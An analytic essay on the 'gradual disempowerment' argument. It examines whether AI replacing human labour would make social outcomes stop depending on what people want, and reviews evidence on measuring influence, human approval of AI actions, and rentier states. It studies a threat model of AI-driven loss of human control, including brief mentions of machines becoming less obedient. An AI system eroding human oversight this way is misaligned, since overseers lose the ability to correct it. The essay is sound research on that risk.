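People now use the word "disempowerment" loosely, applying it to citizens under a dictator, to countries stuck in an arms race that none of them wanted, and to a culture whose songs and jokes no longer come from humans. Under the dictator, outcomes don't depend on what the citizens want, though they depend heavily on what the dictator wants. The arms race may depend on what every country wants and still lead to an outcome none of them wanted. In the third case, people have stopped contributing, but the songs might follow their tastes more closely than ever. Only the first case is clearly the loss in step 5, and even there one human, the dictator, still has influence.

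### Can people lose control that they never had?

Lee objected that people can't lose control they never had. If control means steering society's long-run course, the objection is plausible, but it contradicts none of the argument's seven steps. An outcome can stop depending on what people do even if they never steered it, as happened when the sheep moved the villagers' path. A defender of the argument can therefore drop the phrase "loss of control" and keep everything else.

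The critic can accept this and still object that "loss of control of our own civilization" overstates the loss. The phrase suggests that people were steering, but step 5 describes something closer to people losing the ability to affect some outcomes by complaining. History supports this objection. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, said that for most of history most people had very little control over their governments, and that liberal democracy is a modern aberration. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that schools, news media and government in the United States were already drifting away from the public's interests before AI. If so, AI would speed up a decline that started from a lower point than the argument assumes.

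The critic is right about the phrase but, I think, wrong about the size of the loss. The menu matters a great deal to passengers who can't get food anywhere else. A medieval peasant had no say in who ruled, but a lord with no peasants had no harvest, so the peasant's survival mattered to him. If step 5 happened completely, people would lose even that minimal influence. It never guaranteed their survival, since the Khmer Rouge killed perhaps a fifth of Cambodia's people while relying on them to grow rice. But losing it would leave most people with less influence than their poorest ancestors had, and that would be a large loss even if nobody had ever steered.

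Some steering is at risk too. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think that humanity has at least a little foresight, concern for the long run and ability to coordinate, citing the eradication of smallpox. They also note that a company today can spend money on its owners' or employees' values and survive, partly because its rivals have consciences too and can't expand overnight. AI-run rivals might have neither limitation. People who now steer a firm towards something other than profit could then lose the ability to do so.

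Duvenaud adds that people currently have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. He expects the ability to coordinate to improve while people's influence declines, and he asks whether people will take part in setting up whatever eventually steers the world, or whether machines will outcompete them first and coordinate afterwards. On this view, people might lose their chance to start steering. They would need counterfactual dependence to take that chance, since a group whose wishes change nothing can't put those wishes into a treaty or a constitution.

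### Who exactly would lose it?

Suppose ten people owned every machine on Earth and the machines obeyed them. What happened to society would then depend heavily on what those ten people wanted. Step 5 would be true of nearly everyone, but not of them, and "concentration of power" would describe the result better than "human disempowerment".

The stronger conclusion, that humanity as a whole loses its influence, requires an explanation of how the owners lose theirs. Duvenaud compares them to kings who owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads. He imagines a small group of people who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. They neither produce anything in it nor understand it, and by then AI systems may have a claim to property of their own. He admits he doesn't have "a slam-dunk story" for how the owners lose out.

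Kings, though, lost their power to other people who wanted it, such as ministers, merchants and parliaments. An owner's obedient machines would not want it. The owners would become figureheads only if the machines were less obedient than the scenario supposes, the law stopped recognising the owners' claims, or owners who spent money on anything but growth lost out to competitors. The last of these fits the rest of the argument best, but an owner rich enough to absorb some losses could resist that pressure for a long time. The case that outcomes would stop depending on what most people do is therefore stronger than the case that they would stop depending on what anyone does.

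### If people get what they want anyway

Suppose AI systems ran everything and gave people exactly what they wanted, but for reasons that had nothing to do with their wanting it. It isn't obvious that anyone should mind. Most people want safe streets, good food and time with their children, and someone who has all of these may not care why they have them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi hopes that humans will keep "effective control over the future", but he allows that they could instead plan for a future they don't control and try to make it good. He thinks this is possible but extremely hard, and that the chances look especially bad if people lose control unintentionally.

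Wiblin put the main reply as a question, "why leave it to chance?", and Duvenaud agreed with it. The town's bread shows how much is left to chance. Say that the number of loaves the town wants rises or falls by 500 each year, at random. Bakers who respond within a year are never more than 500 loaves out. The distant factory goes on sending 8,000, and after *n* years its typical error is

*500 × √n loaves*

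which comes to 2,000 after 16 years and 4,000 after 64. (The typical error here is the root mean square, which gives big misses extra weight.) The factory also has nothing pulling it away from the town. In step 6, competition pulls steadily in one direction, and then the gap grows in proportion to the time that has passed, so it soon outruns the random one.

This makes dependence valuable as a means of keeping the match between outcomes and what people want. Pettit would say that match and dependence together are still not enough, because the servant of a kindly master gets what he wants because he wants it, and is still unfree. Another problem is that changing what people want is an easy way to produce a match. Someone who cares only about the match has no grounds to object to a chatbot that persuades its users to like whatever the economy already makes. *Who's in Charge?* does not count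 people as empowered when they act effectively on values that are not authentically their own.

In the good ending Duvenaud describes, people hand over most decisions, but if the AI systems asked them whether they agreed with how things were going, they would give it "two thumbs up". Whether people still have influence depends on what would happen if they disapproved. If the systems would then change course, people have what Pettit calls virtual control, and they keep their influence even though they have handed over the work. If the systems would carry on regardless, there is only a match between what happens and what people want. People's approval would look the same in either case.

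Others would say that what present-day humans want is the wrong standard. If people a thousand years ago had fixed the future to suit themselves, we would have missed a thousand years of moral progress, and our successors might say the same of us. Duvenaud calls this "a moral optical illusion". If we measure progress by closeness to our own values, the past will look worse the further back we go, and the future will look worse too once it moves away from those values. Wiblin objected that this assumes there are no moral facts to discover. If morality is more like science, locking in the views of the year 1000 would have been a mistake. Duvenaud answered that whether moral facts exist makes no practical difference, because competition selects for growth and not for whoever is right about ethics.

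His answer works well against the hope that progress will continue by itself, but it is weaker against someone like the person Wiblin described, who thinks that AI systems will have welfare of their own and fears that humans would exploit them forever. That person has a reason to want human influence to shrink, and the seven steps give them no reason to change their mind, because the steps show at most that people will stop getting what they want. But anyone who cares about match also has to care about dependence, unless they can name something else that would keep outcomes close to people's wishes.

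### Do the remedies need someone to steer?

The point that nobody has ever steered civilisation barely weakens the diagnosis of gradual disempowerment, but it is a serious problem for some of the proposed remedies. Regulation, taxes on AI and international agreements all need an actor who can set a goal and enforce it.

Take a tax in the two-buyer model, where households do a fraction *a* of the spending. If the state takes a fraction *t* of what machine buyers would have spent and gives it to households, their new share is

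*a + t × (1 − a)*

A 50% tax raises *a* from 0.1 to 0.55. If households then want to put 20 percentage points less of their money into buildings, the buildings' share of production falls by 11 points, compared with 2 before the tax. Returning *a* to 0.9 would require a tax of about 89%.

Whoever runs this tax needs a goal for *a*, a way to keep track of it, and the ability to collect from buyers who do nine-tenths of the spending, but doesn't need a view on how many buildings there should be. This is steering, though of one condition and not of society's whole course. Chin and colleagues say that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. The parties to the Montreal Protocol steered CFCs without steering the chemical industry.

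Rules that keep people in their jobs can protect the wrong kind of influence. Duvenaud expects that once machines operate better than surgeons, putting a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible. A law could still require a doctor to sign every decision. But if doctors sign whatever the machine recommends, they contribute to the outcome even though it doesn't depend on them.

Competition between countries makes this harder. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A city with a single government might protect the forest, but if the city grows plot by plot, someone eventually lives next to the last trees and has a strong reason to cut them down. He concludes that the only stable good outcomes probably involve strong global coordination. He finds that frightening too, because a world that coordinated on the wrong thing could be stuck with it.

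Jedlička thinks that this way of talking leaves out how societies behave. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People organise, strike, panic and resist, often in response to what they expect rather than what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe that it will. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause social upheaval before the AI arrives. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's reply to that metaphor, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours, is that technology only opens the door, but military and economic competition "forces us through".

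Jedlička is right that resistance doesn't need anyone to steer it. If a million people refuse to deal with companies that have no human staff, and companies hire people again as a result, the hiring depends counterfactually on the refusal. Dafoe's point is about how long such resistance would last. A society that holds out may lose resources to one that doesn't, so resistance in one place could fade even if the people there never change their minds. Jedlička's examples show that disempowerment might not proceed smoothly, but not that it would stop.

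Other remedies try to keep outcomes dependent on people piece by piece, without anyone directing the whole. For example, if households owned the machines, they would still have income to spend after losing their wages. Duvenaud likes the idea but worries that it is fragile. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Nobody planned to exclude ordinary savers from the leading AI companies, but he notes that in 2025 they often couldn't invest because the companies were private.

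Stronger voting would give people influence that doesn't depend on their income. Duvenaud has two doubts about it. First, politicians may promise to keep humans in the loop but find no workable way to do it, so voters would change the government without changing the policy. Second, if people live on payments from the state, many may become full-time activists for a larger payment, which would give governments a motive to weaken the vote when it matters most.

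AI delegates, which advise people or negotiate for them, come closest to replacing what work used to provide. They could act on a person's wishes in places where she has no job and no time to monitor what happens, much as the doctors acted on the wishes of Sen's unconscious patient. But a government may not want its citizens to have an AI that is good at organising protests. Duvenaud can imagine that the state might keep fully loyal systems for itself and leave everyone else with restricted ones.

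Someone has to bring about each of these changes, but different people can do so without sharing a plan. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867, 1884, 1918 and 1928. Lord Grey, whose government passed the 1832 reform, firmly opposed universal suffrage. Each parliament steered its own change to the rules, but none steered the whole series, which made policy depend on millions more people than before.

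Whether that can work for AI depends on how much a place loses by adopting each piece. A town can give every resident a share in the local data centre and lose little. But if it taxes the data centre at 89%, the owners will build the next one elsewhere, and only an agreement covering both places can prevent that.

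## How can each kind of influence be measured?

Kulveit and colleagues list figures that governments and researchers could track to see whether a policy, such as a joint tax on data centres in two towns, is protecting people's influence. Most of these figures measure how much people do. Few show whether outcomes would change if people wanted something else, and none shows whether anyone is steering.

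| Proposed metric | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP, and AI's share | Contribution |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Contribution |
| Share of widely consumed content that humans mainly make | Contribution |
| Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Contribution |
| How much money AI systems spend unsupervised | Dependence, in part |
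| How well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Dependence |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the rules they live under |

Unsupervised spending is hard to place, because AI shopping agents that pass on their households' wishes leave the dependence intact.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and leave the question open. Measures of contribution can't separate the two, because an architect who hands the drawing to a machine does less of the work but may get a building closer to the one she wanted.

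### Current figures for contribution

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that workers received 53.8% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% is a share of GDP and comes from a different data set, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure a decline over time. The Bureau's series has been falling since about 2000, long before companies made much use of AI.

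The labour share also depends on pay. If every baker in the town took a one-third pay cut and went on baking, labour's share would fall even though the bakers contributed as much as before.

For culture, the measurement depends on whether we count what is produced or what is consumed. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which made up 34% of new uploads but only about 0.5% of plays. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 online articles and classed about half of those from early 2025 as machine-written, but only about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. Kulveit and colleagues ask about widely consumed content, and by that standard people still made most of the music and articles in 2025.

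Consumer spending, about 68% of US GDP in 2025, comes closer to measuring dependence because it resembles *a*, the households' part of spending in the two-buyer model. It is still a rough guide because the official figure includes medical care that government insurance pays for and doesn't show who chose each purchase.

### Does policy follow opinion?

Dependence is harder to measure because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known attempt to measure it for a whole country. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed policy change. For each question they estimated support among people with middle incomes ("average citizens") and people at the 90th percentile of income ("economic elites"). They also recorded the positions of major interest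 groups and whether the change happened within four years.

They then fitted an equation of this form:

*policy change = constant + b₁ × average citizens + b₂ × affluent + b₃ × interest groups + error*

Each *b* estimates how much the chance of a change rises when one group's support rises and the other two stay the same. That is close to the definition of dependence. Bashir (2015) reprints the results:

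| Whose preferences | Estimate when considered alone | Estimate with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have a large effect on policy when the statistical model includes only their preferences. Their estimated effect almost disappears when the model also includes the other groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get the policies they want mainly because richer people want the same ones, so policy matches average citizens' preferences but hardly depends on them.

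The equation can separate the two groups' effects, though, only if there are cases in which the groups want different things, and there are few. The correlation between their support for policies is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey error that affected both groups, and correcting for it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

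Bashir tested whether the method could work at that level by generating artificial data with true effects he had chosen, then analysing them as Gilens and Page had. When the true effect of average citizens was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was still essentially zero in over a fifth of the trials. This error disappeared when he made the groups' preferences less alike.

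This doesn't show that average citizens have influence. By Bashir's own figures, a true effect of 0.41 was only about 40% as likely as a true effect of 0.03 to produce the published result. The result is therefore some evidence for Gilens and Page's conclusion, but much weaker than the gap between 0.03 and 0.76 suggests.

### Who wins when rich and average citizens disagree?

Middle-income and affluent people often rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns gives an imaginary case in which 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more school funding, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both policies, but a politician who followed either group would start with school funding. In the real data, the correlation between the two groups' support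 is still 0.68 on questions where they differ by more than ten points.

Gilens replied that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this result came from 5.1% of the data. He calculated that only about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004 if middle-income people had got their way as often as the affluent on those questions.

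Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, set the regression aside and counted majorities. Most rich people and most middle-income people were on the same side on 89.6% of the policies. That left 185 disagreements:

| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich against | 20 | 58 |

The rich won 98 times (40 + 58) and the middle 87 times (67 + 20). Branham and colleagues conclude that the rich are overrepresented, but not by much.

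However, a win rate measures success, which is partly luck. Only 60 of the 185 proposals passed, and the middle opposed change more often than the rich did. If Congress had ignored everyone and adopted 60 proposals by lottery, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of the actual result. So a nearly even result doesn't show nearly equal influence. Branham and colleagues' adoption rates are more informative. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for those that only the middle favoured. That difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

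### A reanalysis in 2026

Gilens had also tried looking only at policies on which income groups differed by more than ten points. He found that adoption followed the affluent and was almost unrelated to what poorer people wanted. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can create the pattern by itself. The cause is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that appears within each of two groups vanishes or reverses when someone combines them. An invented example shows how it works here, with equal numbers of policies in each cell:

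| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the rich like the policy more | Adopted, if the rich like it less | Adopted, all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | – | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | – | 30% | 30% |

In both middle columns, policies do better when more poor people want them, but the poor seem to have no effect when the columns are combined.

Enns doubts that the higher success rate in the second column always helps the rich, although it could be taken as a sign of their influence. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Most of the affluent opposed the cut, but it still belongs to the set with the higher chance of passing because more of them than of the poor supported it.

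Enns concludes that preferences in these data are too alike to show which income group policy follows, so he doesn't claim to have shown that the poor have influence. He simulated data in which policy followed only the affluent, removed the paradox, and still found an apparent effect of the poor. When he made policy follow only the poor, the affluent appeared to matter just as much. He also notes that a family at the 90th income percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together, so the data can't be used to measure the influence of billionaires.

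Enns finds that policies more popular with the public as a whole are more likely to pass, even after he accounts for the positions of business and other interest groups. This is better evidence that policy depends on public opinion than a simple match between the two, but politicians also shape opinion, and his analysis doesn't rule out that explanation.

*The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) used different evidence, 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015, and also concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. The evidence now seems to prove neither that average Americans have no influence on policy nor that they have as much as the rich.

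### Changing whose votes count

A better test changes whose preferences count while keeping other things the same. Brazil did this by accident in 1998. Voters had to write a candidate's name or number on its paper ballots, and São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note. Many people left the paper blank or made a mistake, and election officials discarded their votes.

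The government developed voting machines mainly to speed up the count. The machines showed a photograph of the candidate and warned voters who typed a number that didn't exist. In 1998 there weren't enough machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compared municipalities just above and just below this line. If these municipalities were otherwise similar, as they were in income, schooling and much else, a sudden jump in outcomes at the line is probably due to the machines.

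Turnout was the same on both sides, but the share of ballots that counted was about 12 percentage points higher with the machines, up from 78%. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate. There was no jump in 1994, when every municipality used paper, or in 2002, when every municipality used machines.

Fujiwara used state governments to test whether policy changed. In a state where 80% of voters lived above the line, those voters switched to machines between 1994 and 1998, and the other 20% switched by 2002. In a state with 30% above the line, most voters switched after 1998. He found that spending rose sooner in states that switched sooner.

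He estimates that making the votes of about a tenth of the electorate count raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by about a third over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, and the share of babies with low birthweight fell by half a point. More educated mothers, who relied less on public clinics, had no such gains. Something else could have caused these changes only if it had favoured one set of states after 1994 and the other after 1998.

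Turnout, a natural measure of how many people take part, would not have shown this change, because as many people went to the polls as before, but more of their preferences were counted.

American states gave women the vote at different times, which allows a similar comparison. Washington did so in 1910, another 24 states followed by 1919, and the Nineteenth Amendment covered the rest in 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, finds that local spending on public health rose sharply after the suffrage laws and paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent fell, so a general improvement in living standards is a less likely explanation.

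*Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* (Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, 2018) compared people who were 15 or younger when their state passed its women's suffrage law with people who were older. School spending rose by 13.9% on average within five years. Black children who grew up entirely under suffrage got about 0.9 years more schooling, and white children in the South got about one year more.

Kose and colleagues also found that senators who had been in office before the change became less likely to vote against progressive bills. No election had replaced them, so the new voters seem to have influenced them directly, perhaps through lobbying or the fear of losing the next election.

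Black children in the South gained even though poll taxes, literacy tests and fear of violence kept most black women there from voting. They benefited partly because states and counties passed on some of the new school money to black schools. So these families got more of what they wanted, but the change depended mainly on what white women wanted.

Both reforms changed whose votes counted, not what anyone wanted, so dependence has to be inferred from where the effects appeared. In Brazil the money went to services that the newly counted voters used, and in the United States it went to children's health, which women's choices seem to emphasise more than men's do. That pattern is hard to explain unless policy followed what the new voters wanted. Neither study measures how responsive governments are today, but the design could be reused. If a welfare agency introduced AI in its largest offices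 first, researchers could compare offices just above and below the size cutoff to see whether decisions still changed when claimants complained.

### When people approve what a machine decides

Many organisations require a person to approve an automated system's recommendations. An obvious way to test whether this approval affects anything is to measure how often people refuse it.

Polish job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, and did so in about 0.6% of cases. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act.

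A reviewer who changes few of a system's recommendations may be careful or careless. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer changes exactly those 20, or 2%. A careless reviewer who changes 20 at random has the same rate but corrects only 0.4 errors on average, so only the careful reviewer improves the outcomes. If the system had made no errors, a careful reviewer would have changed nothing, just like someone who approves everything without reading it.

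We can tell the two apart by inserting deliberate mistakes. In airports, software adds images of guns to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could do the same with a few false recommendations, provided someone removed them before they reached a patient.

When an AI asks for approval less often, people's influence doesn't always weaken. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to Pettit's virtual control.

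### Measuring what people could do

Some researchers have tried to define influence mathematically, as what someone could bring about whether or not they ever do it. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, originally for artificial agents. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information that could get through:

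*empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S)*

Here A is the action, S is the state that follows, and p(A) is the probability of choosing each action. I is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about A. If each action has only one possible result, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

An official whose choice to approve or reject an application always takes effect has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of influence. If the software approves the application whichever button she presses, only one result is possible, and she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she approves every application for a year, the records will look identical in both cases. If her choice takes effect nine times in ten and the opposite happens otherwise, she has about 0.53 bits. If it takes effect only half the time, she has 0 bits, because the result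 then doesn't depend on her choice.

Empowerment captures the counterfactual part of influence well, but it treats all differences between outcomes as equally important. A household that can choose among 16 colours of bread bag has 4 bits of empowerment, while one that can only choose whether there is bread has 1. The measure also assumes that people know what their actions will do. Finally, its value depends on who is counted as the actor. In the landslide referendum, one voter has 0 bits, but the white voters acting together have 1.

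Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure in 2025 that addresses some of these problems. They start from the goals a person might have, and ask how likely she would be to achieve each one if she pursued it, given her limited rationality and how others would probably behave. Her power is then

*W = log₂ (P₁^ζ + P₂^ζ + … + Pₙ^ζ)*

where P₁ to Pₙ are those probabilities. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. Suppose there are four possible goals and ζ is 2. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of them has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone with an even chance at each has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. So does someone who is certain of one goal and has no chance at the rest, even if that one goal happens to be what she wants. That makes W a measure of influence and not of match.

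Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives extra weight to those who have least. In a simple version, X is the sum inside the logarithm for each person, and the score is the total of −1/X across people. If two people each have an X of 4, their combined score is −0.5. If one has 7 and the other 1, the total of X is the same, but the score drops to about −1.14. The score would therefore reflect the inequality if ten people owned every machine, which an average might hide.

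The measure was designed as a goal for AI systems, which would try to keep people powerful. Calculating it requires a model that lists the world's possible states, actions and consequences. Researchers can write one for a small simulated room, but not for a national economy, so nobody can yet calculate how much power the people of a country have. There is also no neutral list of goals, because whoever draws it up decides whether choosing a government counts for more than choosing a meal.

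### Evidence that someone is steering

Steering should leave a record like the Montreal Protocol's, with a stated target, measurements and corrections that worked. The UK has the arrangements needed to steer inflation. The government sets a target of 2%, the Office for National Statistics publishes the rate every month, and the Bank of England raises or lowers interest rates. If inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the governor has to write to the chancellor to explain why.

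UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022 and was back at 2% in May 2024, after the Bank of England had raised its main rate from 0.1% to 5.25%. Energy prices had also fallen steeply, so some of the drop in inflation would have happened anyway. To credit the Bank, we have to estimate what inflation would have been without the rate rises. Evidence of steering therefore has to include evidence of dependence, showing that the outcome would have been different if the steerer had pursued a different goal.

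The statistics can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding influence that exists. With a perfect thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and less on warm days, and the room stays at 20 degrees. Anyone who compared gas use with the room's temperature would find no relationship and might conclude that the boiler does nothing. In a simple comparison like this, the better a steerer controls an outcome, the less its corrections will seem to matter.

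Turning a boiler off for an evening would show whether it was keeping the house warm. A country can't easily do the same with its central bank, but researchers can study times when a steerer was distracted, short of money or slow to notice a problem. If a supervisor has never needed to act, there are no corrections to study. The closest test is a drill, in which someone deliberately creates a small departure from the target and checks whether the supervisor notices and can correct it.

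## Does losing human contribution make outcomes stop depending on people?

The argument about gradual disempowerment rests on the claim that institutions will respond less to what people want as people do less of the work. Nobody has observed this directly, because every society so far has relied on human labour. The nearest evidence comes from governments that needed their people less than most do, or that suddenly needed them more.

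Work alone gives people little influence. Enslaved people grew most of the cotton in the American South before the Civil War and had almost no say in anything, because their owners could force them to work. Foreigners make up about 95% of Qatar's workforce, but they can't vote, and employers can usually replace them. The citizens, who do little of the work, get free health care and schooling. People have leverage when they can refuse to give an institution something it needs and can't easily get elsewhere.

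Even when labour is scarce, workers don't necessarily gain leverage. Labourers in England won higher wages after the Black Death, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later dealt with a shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that scarce labour gives employers a reason both to pay more and to use force.

### What people can withhold

Kulveit and colleagues describe several kinds of leverage, and AI would affect each differently. One is spending, which shrinks if AI takes people's work and they have no other source of money. But a customer's money is worth the same to a company wherever it comes from. Americans aged 65 and over did about 22% of the country's consumer spending in 2022, although most of them had retired. This leverage therefore depends on income rather than work, and people without wages or savings would depend on political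 decisions for their income.

Taxes give people leverage over governments, as they did over the mayor who cared only about tax revenue. A state also needs most people to pay without being forced. Military service gives people similar leverage, since a government that wants millions of motivated soldiers may have to offer them something in return.

Soldiers, police officers and officials can also refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal works only if enough people join in. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters and went to prison, but other commanders obeyed.

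Of these kinds of leverage, refusal depends most directly on people doing the work. Voters can replace lost wages with state payments, but they have no similar substitute for soldiers who might refuse orders. If a crackdown takes 10,000 soldiers, a ruler needs 10,000 people to go along with it, but with autonomous weapons he might need only a few dozen.

### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues use *rentier states* to show what happens when a state needs its citizens less. These states get much of their revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil. If being needed gives citizens influence, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

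Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score varied with oil exports five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's own earlier score. Each percentage point of GDP from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower, or about 1.5 points lower for a state where oil exports made up 45% of GDP, as in Nigeria or Kuwait.

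Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the leverage argument, because farming employs many more people than drilling. It also fits a simpler explanation, since money from farm exports mostly goes to private sellers and money from oil mostly goes to the government.

Ross also looked for the mechanisms behind oil's effect. States that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and businesses were more democratic, and controlling for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the tax effect faded when he allowed two or three years for it to appear. Controlling for military spending shrank the oil effect by only 6%. He quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy. So oil seemed to affect democracy, but the data only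 modestly supported the idea that it did so by freeing rulers from depending on taxpayers.

A bigger problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, using *country fixed effects*. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended that approach with data going back to 1800. They plotted resource wealth against democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight countries democracy seemed to fall as resource wealth rose, in 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. Their statistical tests found no sign that resources harm democracy.

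Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that many of these comparisons had no control group. Oil producers did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed more and faster, so the producers' gains don't show that oil didn't slow their democratisation.

They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favorable terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and the effect of oil now remained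 when each country was compared with itself.

This is better evidence for the leverage argument than the 2001 study, because oil began to hold back democracy at about the time the money began to reach governments. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove the one caused the other. They also estimate that the effect is modest, with oil explaining about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

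Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think even this is too general. They find that any harm to democracy is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped democracy elsewhere. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic while producing a lot of oil, and oil money arguably helped keep Venezuela democratic for decades. Ross still defends a narrower version of the claim. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he says there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

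Keeping an autocracy going is different from ending a democracy. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, but Ross saw no discernible harm to its democracy. His 2001 model predicts that the same oil discovery does less damage to democracy in a richer country. An oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

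Norway was also an established democracy when it found oil. All its adults could vote by 1913, more than fifty years earlier, and the state kept taxing them heavily after the discovery. Established institutions can evidently survive large state revenues that don't come from citizens. But Norway still needed its nurses, teachers and taxpayers, so its experience doesn't show what happens to a democracy that needs hardly anyone.

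### Revolt, war and the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites shared power because they feared revolution. Payments alone would not have kept the poor quiet, they argue, because the poor couldn't trust the payments to continue once the danger had passed.

Suppose labourers could win a revolt this year but have only a one-in-ten chance of being able to win one in each later year. The rich offer them 10 coins a year, but the labourers expect to be paid only in years when they could win a revolt. Over ten years, the offer is therefore worth 10 coins now and about 9 later, or about 19 in all. If a revolt would be worth 40 coins to them, they would reject the offer. A vote that let them secure 5 coins every year would be worth 50, so they would accept that.

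On this theory, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat that produced it. This suggests that people can keep their influence after losing their leverage. But in the 2001 version of the theory, Acemoglu and Robinson added coups, so elites may take the vote back when they have little enough to lose from a coup.

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found evidence for the theory in the Swing riots of 1830, when farm labourers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Great Reform Act followed in 1832.

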